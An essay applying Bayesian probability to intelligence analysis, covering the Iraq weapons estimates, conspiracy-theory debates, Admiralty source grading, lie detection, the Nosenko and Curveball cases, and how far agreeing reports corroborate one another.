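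Suppose an analyst had started with an 80 per cent probability that the nuclear programme existed, and thought there was a 70 per cent chance that the agencies would miss it if it existed. Finding nothing would reduce the odds from 4 to 1 to 2.8 to 1, a probability of about 74 per cent. The analyst could still have believed in the programme, but should have been slightly less sure of it. Greater confidence would have made sense only if the agencies were more likely to find nothing when Iraq had a programme than when it didn't, and there was no evidence like Flyorov's journals to suggest this.

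The commission's main example is the high-strength aluminium tubes that Iraq was trying to buy. Most agencies thought the tubes were for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and called this compelling evidence of a nuclear programme. Iraq said they were for rockets, which analysts called a cover story. Iraq's statement alone was almost no evidence either way, since Iraq would have said the same whether or not it was true. But the tubes also had exactly the same dimensions and material as those in rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. This match was to be expected if the tubes were for rockets, but would have been a remarkable coincidence if they were for centrifuges. An Iraqi official might have chosen rocket tubes as a disguise, but engineers would then have had to build centrifuges from tubes better suited to something else. The Iraq Survey Group later concluded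 that the tubes were for 81-millimetre rockets.

The commission criticised the analysts for not saying how little evidence they had, particularly as much of it was bad, including the inventions of a source known as Curveball. It did not blame them for suspecting Iraq, which had used chemical weapons, hidden its weapons programmes and obstructed inspectors. It also did not think they could easily have learned the truth. Only a handful of Saddam Hussein's closest advisers knew of some of his decisions to stop nuclear work and destroy chemical and biological stocks, so an honest, well-placed Iraqi might have told the Americans that the weapons still existed.

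The estimate also came out nearly two months before United Nations inspectors resumed work in Iraq. The inspectors could visit suspected sites, so they had a better chance than the agencies of finding any programme that existed. If that chance was only 50 per cent, their failure to find one before the invasion in March 2003 should have halved the odds again, leaving them at 1.4 to 1.

### Theories that absorb every objection

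The commission called the belief about the tubes a theory that "almost could not be disproved". Philosophers disagree about whether this fault is typical of conspiracy theories. Dentith and Keeley distinguish generalists, who think that conspiracy theories can be judged as a class, from particularists like themselves, who insist on examining the evidence for each one.

Boudry is a moderate generalist. He accepts that conspiracies happen, but argues that they leave many scattered traces, as Cleland's broken window does. His main example is the claim that the American government blew up the Twin Towers on 11 September 2001. Preparing a large building for demolition takes weeks or months, and would have needed dozens or even hundreds of people. Thousands of motivated believers have looked for evidence of this and found no document, phone record or confession. By contrast, there was plenty of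 evidence for al-Qaeda's plot, and on the evening of the attacks the director of the CIA could tell the president who was responsible.

Boudry argues that missing evidence means little early in an inquiry, because nobody has looked properly. As the search goes on, someone who believes in a conspiracy has to either accept that the missing evidence counts against it or claim that the investigators are part of it. But a larger conspiracy should have left even more traces.

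Kurtis Hagen, a particularist whom Boudry cites, objects that conspiracy theories need not involve vast numbers of people or brilliant plotters. Boudry answers that they tend to grow that way. Both points can be right, because a plot's chance of staying secret depends heavily on its size. Suppose each conspirator has a 2 per cent chance of talking in any year, independently of the others. A plot of 50 people has less than a 1 per cent chance of staying secret for five years, whereas a plot of five people has a 60 per cent chance. Boudry says that a few people could have arranged the murder of President Kennedy, and that an official inquiry might ignore a plot for political reasons without joining it. So the plot does not have to grow every time an inquiry finds nothing.

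Boudry also complains that anyone can produce a conspiracy theory about any event by calling the official story a cover, finding somebody who benefited, and treating missing evidence as proof of the plotters' skill. This recipe yields many theories that contradict one another but all fit the evidence. Some theories that fit the evidence can still be much more likely than others. A perfectly hidden plant and an empty site both fit a failed search, but in the earlier example one was 40 times as likely as the other. The recipe shows that fitting the evidence is not enough to establish a theory, but it leaves open how likely each theory was to begin with.

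A different approach faults the believer. Napolitano (2021), in *Conspiracy Theories and Evidential Self-Insulation*, reserves the term "conspiracy theory" for a belief in a conspiracy that no evidence the believer could normally meet would weaken. In Bayesian terms, this could be rational if the believer were already certain, but nobody can be rationally certain that a secret plot exists. It could also be rational if all the contrary evidence were just as probable with the conspiracy as without it, which Napolitano argues is possible only if the theory is too vague to predict anything. No finding would count against "Someone was behind the attacks and is hiding it", whereas "Officials planted explosives on the steel beams" predicts explosive residue and becomes less likely if investigators do not find enough of it.

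Napolitano also doubts Keeley's suggestion that evidence apparently against a conspiracy could ever support it. His doubt is nearly always justified, but the journals Flyorov read are an exception. A reader who knew less physics might have taken their lack of fission papers as a sign that nobody was working on the subject.

The drawback of Napolitano's definition is that one person can hold a theory stubbornly while another holds it with an open mind. An investigator who calls the first person irrational has learned nothing about whether the theory is true. Believers may also be less immovable than the definition requires. Thomas Costello and colleagues reported in 2024 that short conversations with an AI system that offered counter-evidence reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by about 20 per cent, and that the reduction lasted.

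Dentith (2022), in *Suspicious conspiracy theories*, accepts that some features of a theory should make people wary. One is that it has persisted for years without gaining any evidence. Another, from the philosopher Charles Pigden, is that none of the supposed conspirators has talked, though they had little to lose and much to gain by doing so. But Dentith thinks such features raise only a weak suspicion, which can justify looking at other theories first but does not show that the theory is false. The conspirators may have kept the secret well or threatened anyone who might talk. Keeley judged one theory about the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing to be past its time after only four years, which Dentith thinks may have been too soon.

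The formula for an empty search supports part of this. Years in which nobody looks do not count against a theory, however many pass, but a single thorough search that finds nothing can count heavily against it. But Dentith goes too far in treating the choice of what to investigate as a practical matter rather than one of evidence. It makes sense to investigate a suspicious theory last only if the suspicious feature makes it less likely to be true.

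The two sides may be closer than their labels suggest. Boudry and Napolitano (2023) point out that generalists don't have to reject well-documented plots such as Watergate, and they have come to question the division between the two sides. The sides still disagree about how many plots succeed. Boudry admits that known conspiracies are a biased sample, because they are the ones that came to light. Sober illustrates the same problem with a wide-holed fishing net, which catches only large fish no matter how many small ones are in the lake.

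Boudry's argument is also weaker in dictatorships, where intelligence services do much of their work. He says that missing evidence of a conspiracy is stronger evidence against one in a liberal democracy than in a dictatorship, where the government can intimidate witnesses and obstruct inquiries. An American official's confession to helping blow up the Twin Towers would have drawn the attention of any newspaper in the country, but an Iraqi scientist who revealed a secret weapons programme in 2002 would have risked his life.

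## Grading a source and judging whether it lies

When someone in a dictatorship does take the risk of talking, often only one or two intelligence officers ever meet him. Analysts elsewhere have to decide how far to believe a person they know only from a report. British naval intelligence devised a shorthand for this problem in the Second World War, and NATO still uses it. In the Admiralty code, the officer who passes on a report attaches a letter for source reliability, meaning how far others can trust the source to know the truth and report it. He also attaches a number for information credibility, meaning how believable the report is, whoever supplied it. Icard (2024), in *A Dynamic Logic for Information Evaluation in Intelligence*, sets out the official definitions, which come to roughly this:

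| Letter | Source reliability | Number | Information credibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable: no doubts, and a perfect record | 1 | Confirmed: independent sources agree |
| B | Usually reliable: minor doubts, right most of the time | 2 | Probably true: unconfirmed, but fits the other information |
| C | Fairly reliable: some doubts, has been right before | 3 | Possibly true: unconfirmed, fits some of the other information |
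| D | Not usually reliable: serious doubts, has been right before | 4 | Doubtful: possible, but nothing else on the subject |
| E | Unreliable: a record of invalid information | 5 | Improbable: other information contradicts it |
| F | No basis for judging, as with a new source | 6 | No basis for judging |

The letters cover both honesty and competence, so a truthful sentry with bad eyesight and a sharp-eyed liar could both get a D. They also depend heavily on a source's track record, which a deceiver can build up. The double agent Garbo would have earned at least a B by 1944. The numbers mainly measure agreement with what analysts already have. A true report of missiles in Cuba in September 1962 went against most of what the CIA believed and might well have received a 5.

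Even "usually reliable" can mean either that a source warns of most attacks or that most of his warnings are correct. Suppose a source warns of nine out of ten real attacks but also gives 20 false warnings. Only 9 of his 29 warnings, or 31 per cent, are correct, so one officer might call him usually reliable and another might not.

### How officers use the grades

NATO tells officers to judge the letter and the number independently, which guards against counting a source's reputation twice. That would happen if an officer raised a report from 3 to 2 because he trusted the source, and an analyst then gave it extra weight because the letter was B.

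In practice officers do not grade the source and the information independently. In 1968 Baker, McKendry and Mace studied 695 grades from American army field exercises. Icard reports that the letter and number matched, as in A1 or C3, in 87 per cent of cases. About three quarters of the grades were B2, and officers never used 21 of the 36 possible combinations. Irwin and Mandel (2019), in *Improving information evaluation for intelligence production*, argue that such scales hide subjective judgement when they should guide it. They think B2 is popular because it lets an officer recommend a report without looking overconfident or uncritical. In a follow-up to the 1968 study, officers on an intelligence course chose a different letter from the instructors' about 15 per cent of the time and a different number about 49 per cent of the time. A flow chart meant to lead them to the right grade did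 not help.

Samet (1975), in *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, tested how people interpret the grades. He asked 37 American captains near the end of an intelligence course to imagine a report that the enemy would attack their camp the next day, and to estimate the chance of an attack under each combination from A1 to E5. On average they gave A1 a 96 per cent chance and E5 a 14 per cent chance. When the letter and number conflicted, the number affected their estimates more. They gave an improbable report from a completely reliable source (A5) a 38 per cent chance, and a confirmed report from an unreliable one (E1) a 75 per cent chance. A drop of two grades in the letter lowered the estimate about as much as a drop of one grade in the number.

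Individual officers' answers varied widely around these averages. "Possibly true" on its own meant a 40 per cent chance to one captain and an 80 per cent chance to another. Twenty-seven of the 37 officers expected a report's letter and number to go together, and 24 said they could not truly judge the two separately. Samet also excluded 12 other officers whose answers were incoherent, so officers in general probably agree even less about what the grades mean.

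Samet thought it reasonable for the number to matter more. The army defined it as the probability that the reported fact was true given everything else known, and a source's reliability is only a means of judging that probability. He proposed replacing both grades with a single probability.

Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) found the two grades more evenly balanced when they tested 74 Canadian and British analysts and 175 members of the public. They showed participants only the grades, with no story about a camp. The analysts thought an E1 report slightly more likely to be accurate than an A5, but made no distinction between C1 and A3. When asked how trustworthy the information was, they gave more weight to the source. The missing story may explain why the result differed from Samet's, but he had also asked about the chance of an attack rather than the quality of the information.

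Kelly and colleagues asked most of their questions twice to see how consistent the answers were. An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers had suggested that people are more consistent when the letter and number agree. That result may have come from the scoring, which tended to give smaller errors to answers near 0 or 100, the kind that grades such as A1 and E5 attract. Under a new scoring rule, answers in both the old and the new data were most consistent when the letter and number differed moderately. But the new rule slightly penalises extreme answers, so the question is still open.

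Icard has tried to repair the code with formal logic. He starts from Samet's finding and puts the number first, so that a message's content sets its initial plausibility. The letter then raises or lowers that plausibility, as later evidence would. Because officers tend to treat A to C as good, D and E as bad, and F as in between, and group the numbers in the same way, Icard also uses a three-by-three grid. He matches it to nine kinds of message, depending on whether the content is true, false or vague and whether the source is honest, dishonest or imprecise.

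Icard ranks these nine by quality, and his logic scores them in the same order. This shows only that the two are consistent, because he chose both the ranking and the rules. He also puts an honest mistake above a lie that happens to be true, because the liar means to deceive, but that is debatable. A commander who wants to know where an invasion will land would do better with the accidental truth, which is why the Twenty Committee was so afraid of Ostro.

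### How well people detect lies

A source's grade depends partly on whether he is honest, and people are bad at judging this. In 2006 the psychologists Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined studies in which more than 24,000 people tried to distinguish lies from true statements without special equipment. The participants were right 54 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. They recognised 61 per cent of the true statements but only 47 per cent of the lies. Police officers and other professionals did no better than students.

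People judged 47 per cent of lies and 39 per cent of true statements to be lies, so the judgement "he is lying" is only 1.2 times as likely when the speaker is lying as when he isn't. This number is the likelihood ratio. Suppose an officer thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that an informant is lying, and feels sure of it after an hour with him. The officer's estimate should rise to about 23 per cent.

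People correctly identify lies less often than truths, partly because they tend to believe what they are told. *Judging Truth* describes this tendency as roughly Bayesian and says it generally makes people more accurate, presumably because most of the claims they meet are true. It helps less in an intelligence office that attracts fabricators and planted sources.

A 2011 meta-analysis by Maria Hartwig and Bond traced most of the failure to the liars, who behave so much like honest people that they give an observer very little evidence of lying. Bruno Verschuere and colleagues reported a more hopeful result in 2023. In nine studies, they told people to ignore everything except how detailed an account was, and people using this rule judged correctly between 59 and 79 per cent of the time. This rule would probably work less well on professionals such as the British double agents, whose reports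 contained details from real visits.

Questioning can also be designed to expose a liar. In a 2006 experiment by Hartwig and colleagues, 82 Swedish police trainees each questioned a mock suspect. Half had been trained to hold back the evidence until the suspect had given his own account. Guilty suspects questioned this way tended to deny things that the evidence proved. The trained interviewers correctly judged whether the suspect was lying 85 per cent of the time, compared with 56 per cent for the others. But the technique works only when the interviewer has relevant evidence that the suspect doesn't know about. An intelligence officer meeting a stranger who offers secrets may have no such evidence.

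### One source who may be planted

An officer can rarely be sure that a source is honest, so it helps to work out how much a little doubt should weaken his report. Suppose an honest source knows the truth about a claim half the time and otherwise guesses, with an even chance of saying yes or no. If the claim is true, he will assert it whenever he knows and half the times he guesses, or 75 per cent of the time. If it is false, he will assert it only when he guesses wrongly, or 25 per cent of the time. His report therefore has a likelihood ratio of 3.

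Now suppose there is a 20 per cent chance that he is planted, and that a planted source asserts the claim whenever it is false and never when it is true. The chance of hearing a true claim from him is 0.8 × 0.75, or 60 per cent. The chance of hearing a false one is 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2, or 40 per cent. The ratio has fallen from 3 to 1.5. If *q* is the chance that he is planted, then:

likelihood ratio = 0.75(1 − *q*) / (0.25(1 − *q*) + *q*)

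The ratio reaches 1 when *q* is one third, and the report is then worthless. When *q* is higher, the report counts against the claim. If *q* is one half, the ratio is 0.6, so an analyst should think missiles less likely after the source reports them.

That reversal depends on what the opponent wants. He may have the planted source assert the claim whether or not it is true, perhaps to exaggerate the strength of his army. If there is a 20 per cent chance that the source is planted in this way, the ratio is 2, and it never falls below 1 however likely the source is to be planted. Or the opponent may pass on the truth through someone he expects the analyst to disbelieve, as the Soviet Union did with the Cuban émigrés. If the planted source speaks only when the claim is true, the ratio rises to 4. An analyst who has decided that a source is planted still has to work out what the opponent wants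 him to believe.

Under the model, officers also have some excuse for linking the letter to the number. In 1,000 cases with the original kind of planted source, where the claim is true only 10 per cent of the time, honest sources will assert it 240 times and planted ones 180 times. Planted sources therefore make 43 per cent of the assertions, up from the 20 per cent that the analyst began with. If the claim had been true 90 per cent of the time, their share would have been about 3 per cent. An unlikely claim is thus a reason to reconsider the source, and an officer may properly change both grades on hearing one, as long as the analyst who receives the grades knows that both changed for the same reason.

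### Five ways of judging Yuri Nosenko

The CIA argued for years about whether Yuri Nosenko, an officer of the KGB, the Soviet security service, was a plant. He first offered the agency information in Geneva in 1962 and defected early in 1964, about ten weeks after the assassination of President Kennedy. The assassin, Lee Harvey Oswald, had lived in the Soviet Union, and Nosenko said that he had seen the KGB's file on Oswald and that the KGB had never used him. CIA officers who thought Nosenko was a plant kept him in solitary confinement for about three years. An internal review cleared him in 1968, and the agency later paid him as a consultant.

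Richards Heuer, a CIA operations officer who became an expert on how analysts reason, examined the argument in his 1987 article *Nosenko: Five Paths to Judgment*. According to the CIA's article *Remembering Richards J Heuer*, by 1975 he feared that his position in the affair would keep him from rising further in operations. He found that officers had used five ways of deciding whether a source was genuine.

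**Motive.** An analyst can ask what the opponent would gain from deception. Moscow badly wanted Washington to believe that the Soviets had no part in Kennedy's assassination, and the KGB defector Yuri Nosenko brought that message. But Moscow would have had the same motive to send the message if it was true. Even proof that the KGB had sent Nosenko would not have shown that Oswald worked for the KGB.

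**Anomalies and inconsistencies.** Tennent Bagley, who had met Nosenko in Geneva, based his case against him mainly on faults in Nosenko's story. Nosenko had claimed to be a lieutenant colonel when he was a captain, and he later admitted inventing a telegram that recalled him to Moscow. How much these lies matter depends on how often genuine defectors tell similar ones to seem more important. If 70 per cent of planted defectors and 50 per cent of genuine ones did so, such lies would be only 1.4 times as likely from a plant as from a genuine defector. Those who shared Bagley's suspicions did not always have a sound basis for comparison. A CIA memorandum of March 1964 called Nosenko's information on Soviet affairs suspiciously meagre for a man of his background. A later internal critique said this was wrong, and that nobody had asked the three people in the clandestine service who were qualified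 to judge.

An officer can also use a litmus test, which compares a new source with one he already trusts. James Angleton, the head of CIA counterintelligence, trusted Anatoliy Golitsyn, who had defected from the KGB in 1961 and warned that false defectors would follow to discredit him. Nosenko failed the test because he contradicted Golitsyn, but an honest defector would also have failed wherever Golitsyn was mistaken. Jones's liquid-oxygen test was safer because it compared informants' reports with wreckage.

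Nosenko's defenders cited the secrets he had given away as evidence that he was genuine. He helped the British identify John Vassall, an Admiralty clerk who was spying for Moscow, and he told the Americans about microphones in their Moscow embassy, where they found more than 40. His critics answered that Golitsyn had already given leads to both, so the KGB had little left to lose. This argument depends on what the KGB thought it had already lost, which the CIA could only guess.

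The last way to judge a source is a **predictive test**. The analyst works out what should happen later if the source is genuine and what should happen if he is not, then waits. Angleton and his allies suspected that the KGB had sent Nosenko to protect a spy inside the CIA. Their long hunt for the spy ruined several careers and found nobody, and later KGB defectors said that Nosenko was genuine. Both were better evidence than any argument about motive, but the CIA had neither in 1964, when it had to decide what to do with Nosenko.

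The officers disagreed for so long largely because they were not weighing the same evidence. Those who began with motive and the inconsistencies in Nosenko's story tended to conclude that he was planted, while those who added up the secrets he had betrayed tended to think him genuine. Heuer thought that each approach was legitimate but too weak to use alone, and that applying all five approaches showed Nosenko to be genuine. According to an internal history of the case that the CIA released in 2022, nobody can understand the affair without knowing how the agency was organised and worked from day to day. Bagley never accepted Heuer's conclusion, and in 2007 he published a book in which he argued that Nosenko had been a plant.

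### What a source is reliable about

Nosenko lied about his rank and was right about the microphones, so a single letter grade would have misdescribed him. Honest sources can be just as uneven. Jones recalled that in 1940 or 1941 the crew of a British anti-aircraft battery reported a German aircraft showing a light at 26,000 feet. The light was there, but it was the planet Venus, and 26,000 feet was the last mark on their range scale. Some of the RAF's calmest and most experienced bomber pilots, though good judges of how to fly a bomber, wrongly believed that switching on their radar identification sets put German searchlights out of action. The Germans learned to find bombers by the signals from the sets, and many crews died before the RAF persuaded the rest to switch them off.

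As a remedy, Samet briefly suggested keeping separate reliability ratings for each kind of information that a frequent source provides. Charles Kittel had in effect done this with the minesweeper crews, whom he trusted only on whether an explosion was to port or starboard. The crews looked excellent on the Admiralty scale because they were honest and experienced and had seen every explosion themselves. Kittel's British colleague treated them as an A throughout.

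The crews deserved an A for reporting which side the mine was on and an E for reporting its distance. Suppose, with invented figures, that they named the correct side 95 per cent of the time. A report of "port" would then make the odds that the mine was to port 19 times higher. If their distances were no better than guesses, a report of "200 yards" would not change the odds on the distance, and plotting it on a chart as a measurement would blur any pattern the sides had begun to show.

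## When agreeing reports corroborate each other

On the Admiralty scale, an officer marks a report 1 when independent sources agree on it. Their independence is harder to establish than their agreement. Suppose an analyst gives a claim a 10 per cent chance of being true and asks three sources about it. Each would assert it 75 per cent of the time if it were true and 25 per cent of the time if it were false, so each report has a likelihood ratio of 3. All three assert it. If the sources are independent, the ratios multiply to 3 × 3 × 3 = 27, which raises the odds from 1:9 to 27:9, a probability of 75 per cent.

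If the second and third sources are only repeating the first, they would have agreed with him whether he was right or wrong, so each of their reports has a likelihood ratio of 1. The combined ratio stays at 3, and the probability of the claim rises only to 25 per cent. An analyst who counts such reports separately mistakes circular reporting, in which one original report reaches the analyst by several routes, for corroboration.

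Independent sources can have a lot in common. Three people who saw the same rocket will agree because of the rocket, which is what an analyst wants. Agreeing reports corroborate each other less when one source's mistake makes the same mistake more likely in another.

Often the analyst cannot tell which case he is in. If he thinks there is an even chance that the three reports share an origin, the probability of hearing all three is:

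if the claim is true: ½ × 0.75³ + ½ × 0.75 ≈ 0.586

if the claim is false: ½ × 0.25³ + ½ × 0.25 ≈ 0.133

The ratio is about 4.4, and the probability that the claim is true rises to only 33 per cent. Even a 10 per cent chance of a common origin cuts the ratio from 27 to less than 12. This is because three independent sources will very rarely all be wrong together, so if the claim is false, a common origin is by far the most likely explanation for their agreement.

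Asking more sources doesn't help. If the analyst asks ten and all ten say yes, the ratio falls to about 3.2, because sources who are right three times in four should sometimes disagree. When all ten agree, they have probably copied one another.

### Rumours with a single origin

Before the war Jones had to investigate a story that English families kept bringing back from holidays in Germany. Their car would stop on a country road, usually at the edge of a wood, and a sentry would step out and tell them special tests were in progress. Later he would return and say they could start the engine, which fired at once. People concluded that the Germans had a ray that stopped engines.

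Somebody in Britain deliberately spread a rumour that the British also had a ray that could stop engines. Intelligence officers soon received many accounts of engines failing in England, full of convincing detail. In one, set on Salisbury Plain, the family in the car were Quakers, who were well known for telling the truth. All of these stories came from the rumour, so even together they were no evidence of a British ray.

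The German stories were based on a real event. Engineers were measuring signal strength around the first two German television towers, and sentries stopped the traffic because interference from car engines spoiled the readings. To turn this into a story about a ray, a driver had only to say that his engine had failed before the sentry arrived. Jones learned this after two years of inquiry, from a radio announcer who had escaped from Frankfurt. He could not have worked out from the number of stories which country's ray stories were based on a real event.

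One set of documents can likewise produce several agreeing reports. In late 2001 and early 2002, a foreign service gave the CIA three reports about an Iraqi deal to buy uranium from Niger. According to *Case Study*, all three were based on the same forged papers. One of the papers dated a meeting "Wednesday, July 7, 2000", but that day was a Friday.

### What agreement can prove

In 1946 the American philosopher C. I. Lewis argued that individually unreliable witnesses can together make something highly probable if each arrived at the story independently. Suppose a secret laboratory is in one of 100 villages, all equally likely. Two informants each have a 1 in 5 chance of knowing which, and otherwise name one at random. If one informant names a village, there is a 21 per cent chance that he is right. If both name the same village, the chance is 87 per cent, because two guessers would rarely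 pick the same name. Agreement on an unexpected detail is much stronger evidence than agreement on a yes or a no. If there were only two villages, the informants' agreement would raise the probability from 50 to just 69 per cent.

How strongly agreeing reports corroborate each other depends on how people guess. Suppose one of the 100 villages is notorious, and informants who don't know the answer name it half the time. If both informants name that village, the chance that they are right is about 2 per cent. Although they have never met, their guesses tend to match because each knows what the questioner expects to hear.

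Laurence BonJour argued in 1985 that agreement between independent witnesses could establish the truth even if no witness was at all credible alone. Michael Huemer, Erik Olsson, and Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann later proved that under certain conditions it cannot. *Explanatory coherence and the impossibility of confirmation by coherence* (Poston 2021) examines their results. The village example shows why agreement can fail in this way. Informants who know nothing are as likely to agree on a wrong village as on the right one, so their agreement has a likelihood ratio of 1.

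Philosophers care about this because of coherentism, the theory that a belief is justified by how well it fits with other beliefs. Olsson thinks the results refute coherentism. In *Witness agreement and the truth-conduciveness of coherentist justification*, Roche accepts that witnesses need some credibility of their own but denies that this refutes the theory. He argues that a coherentist can give each belief some credibility, as long as that credibility comes from other beliefs. The result is useful to an analyst either way, because informants with no access to the facts add no evidence, however many there are and however well they agree.

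A second theorem concerns stories whose parts come from different people. In *An Impossibility Result for Coherence Rankings*, Bovens and Hartmann prove that no way of ranking stories by coherence can ensure that the more coherent story always deserves more belief, everything else being equal. Take two invented stories, each with three parts that three informants report separately. Each story is wholly true in 100 cases out of 1,000. In the other 900 cases, the first story always has two false parts, while the second has one false part in 200 cases and three in 700. If the informants are ten times as likely to report a true part as a false one, hearing all three parts makes the first story 92 per cent likely to be wholly true, and the second 83 per cent. If they are only twice as likely, the figures are 31 and 35 per cent. Which story hangs together better therefore can't be settled without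 first specifying how reliable the informants are.

Bovens and Hartmann also found exceptions to the common assumption that varied evidence confirms more than the same amount of evidence from one source. Suppose a source has a 20 per cent chance of being perfectly reliable, and otherwise says yes at random one time in five. Two yeses from the same source have a likelihood ratio of 7.25, while one yes from each of two such sources has a ratio of about 5.1. A random source would seldom say yes twice in a row, so the second yes is evidence that the source is reliable.

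Claveau (2013), in *The Independence Condition in the Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, objected that unreliable sources are often biased rather than random. If one in five unreliable sources always says yes and the rest always say no, a second yes from the same source adds nothing. The ratio stays at 2.25, against 5.1 for two different sources, so different sources again give stronger support. But Claveau and Grenier, in *The Variety-of-Evidence Thesis*, find that they do not always do so, however likely the sources are to be unreliable. Claveau's case should most worry an analyst with a human source, because a liar who keeps to his story is biased and will repeat it whenever he is asked.

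### Curveball

Rafid Ahmed Alwan, an Iraqi chemical engineer, flew into Munich in November 1999 and asked for asylum. He first said he had embezzled government money. *How U.S. Fell Under the Spell of 'Curveball'* (Los Angeles Times, 2005) reports that he then told German intelligence officers he had led a team that fitted out lorries to brew biological weapons. They questioned him from January 2000 to September 2001, and he became known as Curveball.

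The German service, the BND, questioned Curveball in a mixture of Arabic, English and German. It sent summaries in German to a Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) team in Munich, which translated them into English and wrote its own summaries. The DIA then passed 95 reports to the CIA's weapons analysts, and CIA artists drew the lorries from Curveball's rough sketches. The Germans would not let the Americans question him, saying that he hated Americans and spoke no English. But an American doctor who took a blood sample from him in May 2000 noticed that he spoke excellent English and had a hangover.

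Jones had observed that in a chain like this, people nearer the user treat each link as if it stood for the source. The CIA's analysts treated the DIA this way, but DIA officials saw themselves as a "conduit" and left the analysts to decide whether Curveball was telling the truth. The BND officers told the Americans that they could not verify his claims, but were reassured to hear, many times, that there were "three or four sources". Tyler Drumheller, the head of the CIA's European division, heard from a German officer in the autumn of 2002 that Curveball might be a fabricator, but thought little of it at first because he assumed there was plenty of other reporting.

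There was very little corroboration, because Curveball supplied about 100 detailed reports on mobile laboratories and three other sources supplied only one each. If an analyst had judged each of Curveball's reports to be only 1.1 times as likely if the laboratories existed as if they didn't, and had treated all 100 as independent, he would have multiplied the odds that they existed by nearly 14,000. No analyst did this calculation, but the commission noticed that a "daily drumbeat" of reports gives an impression of confirmation even when they all come from one man.

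The *Los Angeles Times* reported that the three other sources all turned out to be frauds. One took back his story in October 2003. Another, a former Iraqi major whom an exile group had brought forward, was known to be a fabricator by May 2002. The DIA issued a warning about him but did not withdraw his report or attach the warning to it, so analysts had to remember which report was his. By July they were using it again. In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell told the United Nations that an eyewitness account of the mobile laboratories had been "corroborated by other sources". Prados (2007), in *The Record on Curveball*, identifies that account as Curveball's.

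The CIA's investigators found no sign that the exile group had coached Curveball, but he and the other sources may not have needed coaching. United Nations inspectors had suspected since the early 1990s that Iraq was making germs in lorries. In 1994 they stopped lorries marked "Tip Top Ice Cream" and found ice cream inside. Like the informants who named the notorious village, several exiles who wanted something from the West could have arrived at the same story separately.

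Analysts also relied on details they could confirm. In December 2002 one of them argued that she had confirmed many of Curveball's details on the Internet. "Exactly, it's on the Internet!" a sceptical colleague answered. "That's where he got it too." Other checks confirmed only the locations of certain buildings, which a man who had worked for the Iraqi government would know whether or not he had built any germ lorries. A CIA memorandum said that American contractors had replicated his design and that it worked. The arms control expert Milton Leitenberg investigated and concluded that the contractors had made only drawings, according to *A Postscript on Mobile Iraqi BW Labs* (Aftergood, 2006).

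One check could distinguish a true account from a false one. In 2001 two foreign services pointed out that satellite photographs of the main site, Djerf al-Naddaf, showed a wall across the path that the lorries were supposed to take. Most analysts decided that the wall was temporary, because they had information that the Iraqis had once broken and rebuilt part of it. In February 2003, a few days after Powell's speech and a month before the United States invaded Iraq, United Nations inspectors visited the site and found a permanent wall, according to a commission footnote reproduced in Arms Control Wonk's *UNMOVIC Discredited "Curveball" in February 2003*.

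After the invasion, some of the analysts who had believed Curveball went to Baghdad to investigate his past. They found a personnel file showing that his employer had fired him in 1995, the year he had supposedly started work on the lorries. The people he had named as the designers had never heard of him. He had described an accident in 1998 that killed 12 workers, but travel records obtained in January 2004 showed that he was outside Iraq at the time. When a CIA officer was finally able to question him that March, he could not explain the wall. In May, the CIA declared his reports fabricated. In 2011 he told *The Guardian* that he had made the story up to bring down Saddam Hussein, as RFE/RL reported, though the CIA thought he had wanted asylum.

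The personnel file and the travel records were good evidence because the clerks who made them did not know anyone would use them to test a story about biological weapons. The German circular about petrol coupons was good evidence for the same reason.

### Agreeing on the place but not the thing

Jones's three informants from Mont Pinçon in 1941 agreed much less than the sources on Iraq, and they were more useful. They reported an aerodrome, a gun and a radio mast. If they had copied from each other, they would have described the same thing, so they were probably at least partly independent.

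How much the reports were worth as evidence depends on the question. If each was three times as likely when the Germans were building something on the hill as when they were not, three independent reports would raise the probability that they were building something from 10 per cent to 75 per cent, as in the first example. But only one informant described an aerodrome, and the other two contradicted that description. If the first report multiplies the odds of an aerodrome by 3 and each contrary report divides them by 3, together they multiply the odds by 3 × ⅓ × ⅓, or ⅓, so an aerodrome is less likely than it was before the reports.

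Jones in effect kept what the informants' reports had in common, dropped the rest and made his own guess based on the site. He still needed the photographs that confirmed his guess, because the three informants might have heard the same rumour that the Germans were busy on the hill and each added different details.

### More channels, and deeper ones

Jones compared an intelligence service to a head that learns about the world through sight, hearing, smell and touch. An opponent will try to block these channels or send consistent false signals through as many of them as he can. Jones's lemma is that more channels make deception harder. Besides adding channels, he advised making each one more searching, so that a forged signal is less likely to pass for a real one.

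Suppose a deceiver has an 80 per cent chance of producing a convincing fake in any one channel. With five independent channels, his chance of succeeding in all of them is 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent. If closer examination cuts his chance in each channel to 60 per cent, his overall chance falls to about 8 per cent. Using several independent channels and examining each one closely therefore works better than doing either alone.

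Agreeing reports corroborate each other only if they come through separate channels. Germany had many agents in Britain, but since the British controlled them, they amounted to a single channel. A collector can also join channels by accident. Jones warned that a source who hears too much about what his service already knows may unconsciously colour his reports to match. An extra channel also doesn't help an analyst who won't let it count against his theory. The satellite photographs of Djerf al-Naddaf were a second channel and gave the right answer two years before the war, but analysts didn't let them count against the theory they already held.

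### Repeating an experiment

In science, corroboration usually means replication by somebody else. This guards well against luck and fraud, but less well against a mistake that both experimenters make.

The pilots of Germany's leading beam-bombing unit made such a mistake in 1940 or soon after. They suspected that British observers were switching on red lights under German bombers to guide British fighters. They tested the idea for three weeks and reported that they had confirmed it. Jones, who was following this from London, knew that the British were doing no such thing. The same crews had looked for red lights each night over a country at war, and had seen some that had nothing to do with guiding fighters.

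Laboratories can share a faulty material as well as a faulty method. Suppose a chemical used in a test has a 10 per cent chance of being contaminated, and a contaminated batch always gives a positive result. However many laboratories use that batch, their agreement on a positive result has a likelihood ratio of at most 10, because even if the claim is false, there is at least a 10 per cent chance that they will all get that result. Their agreement can therefore raise the probability of a claim from 10 per cent to at most 53 per cent. If other laboratories get the same result with a different chemical that has an independent 10 per cent chance of contamination, the maximum likelihood ratio rises to 100 and the probability can reach 92 per cent.

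Biologists discovered a similar problem in 1966, when the geneticist Stanley Gartler reported that many human cell lines shared a genetic marker, although laboratories believed they had grown the lines from different people's tissues. The marker suggested that HeLa, a vigorous line grown from a sample of Henrietta Lacks's tumour taken in 1951, had overrun the others. Two teams that thought they were studying different tissues could agree because both were studying her cancer cells.

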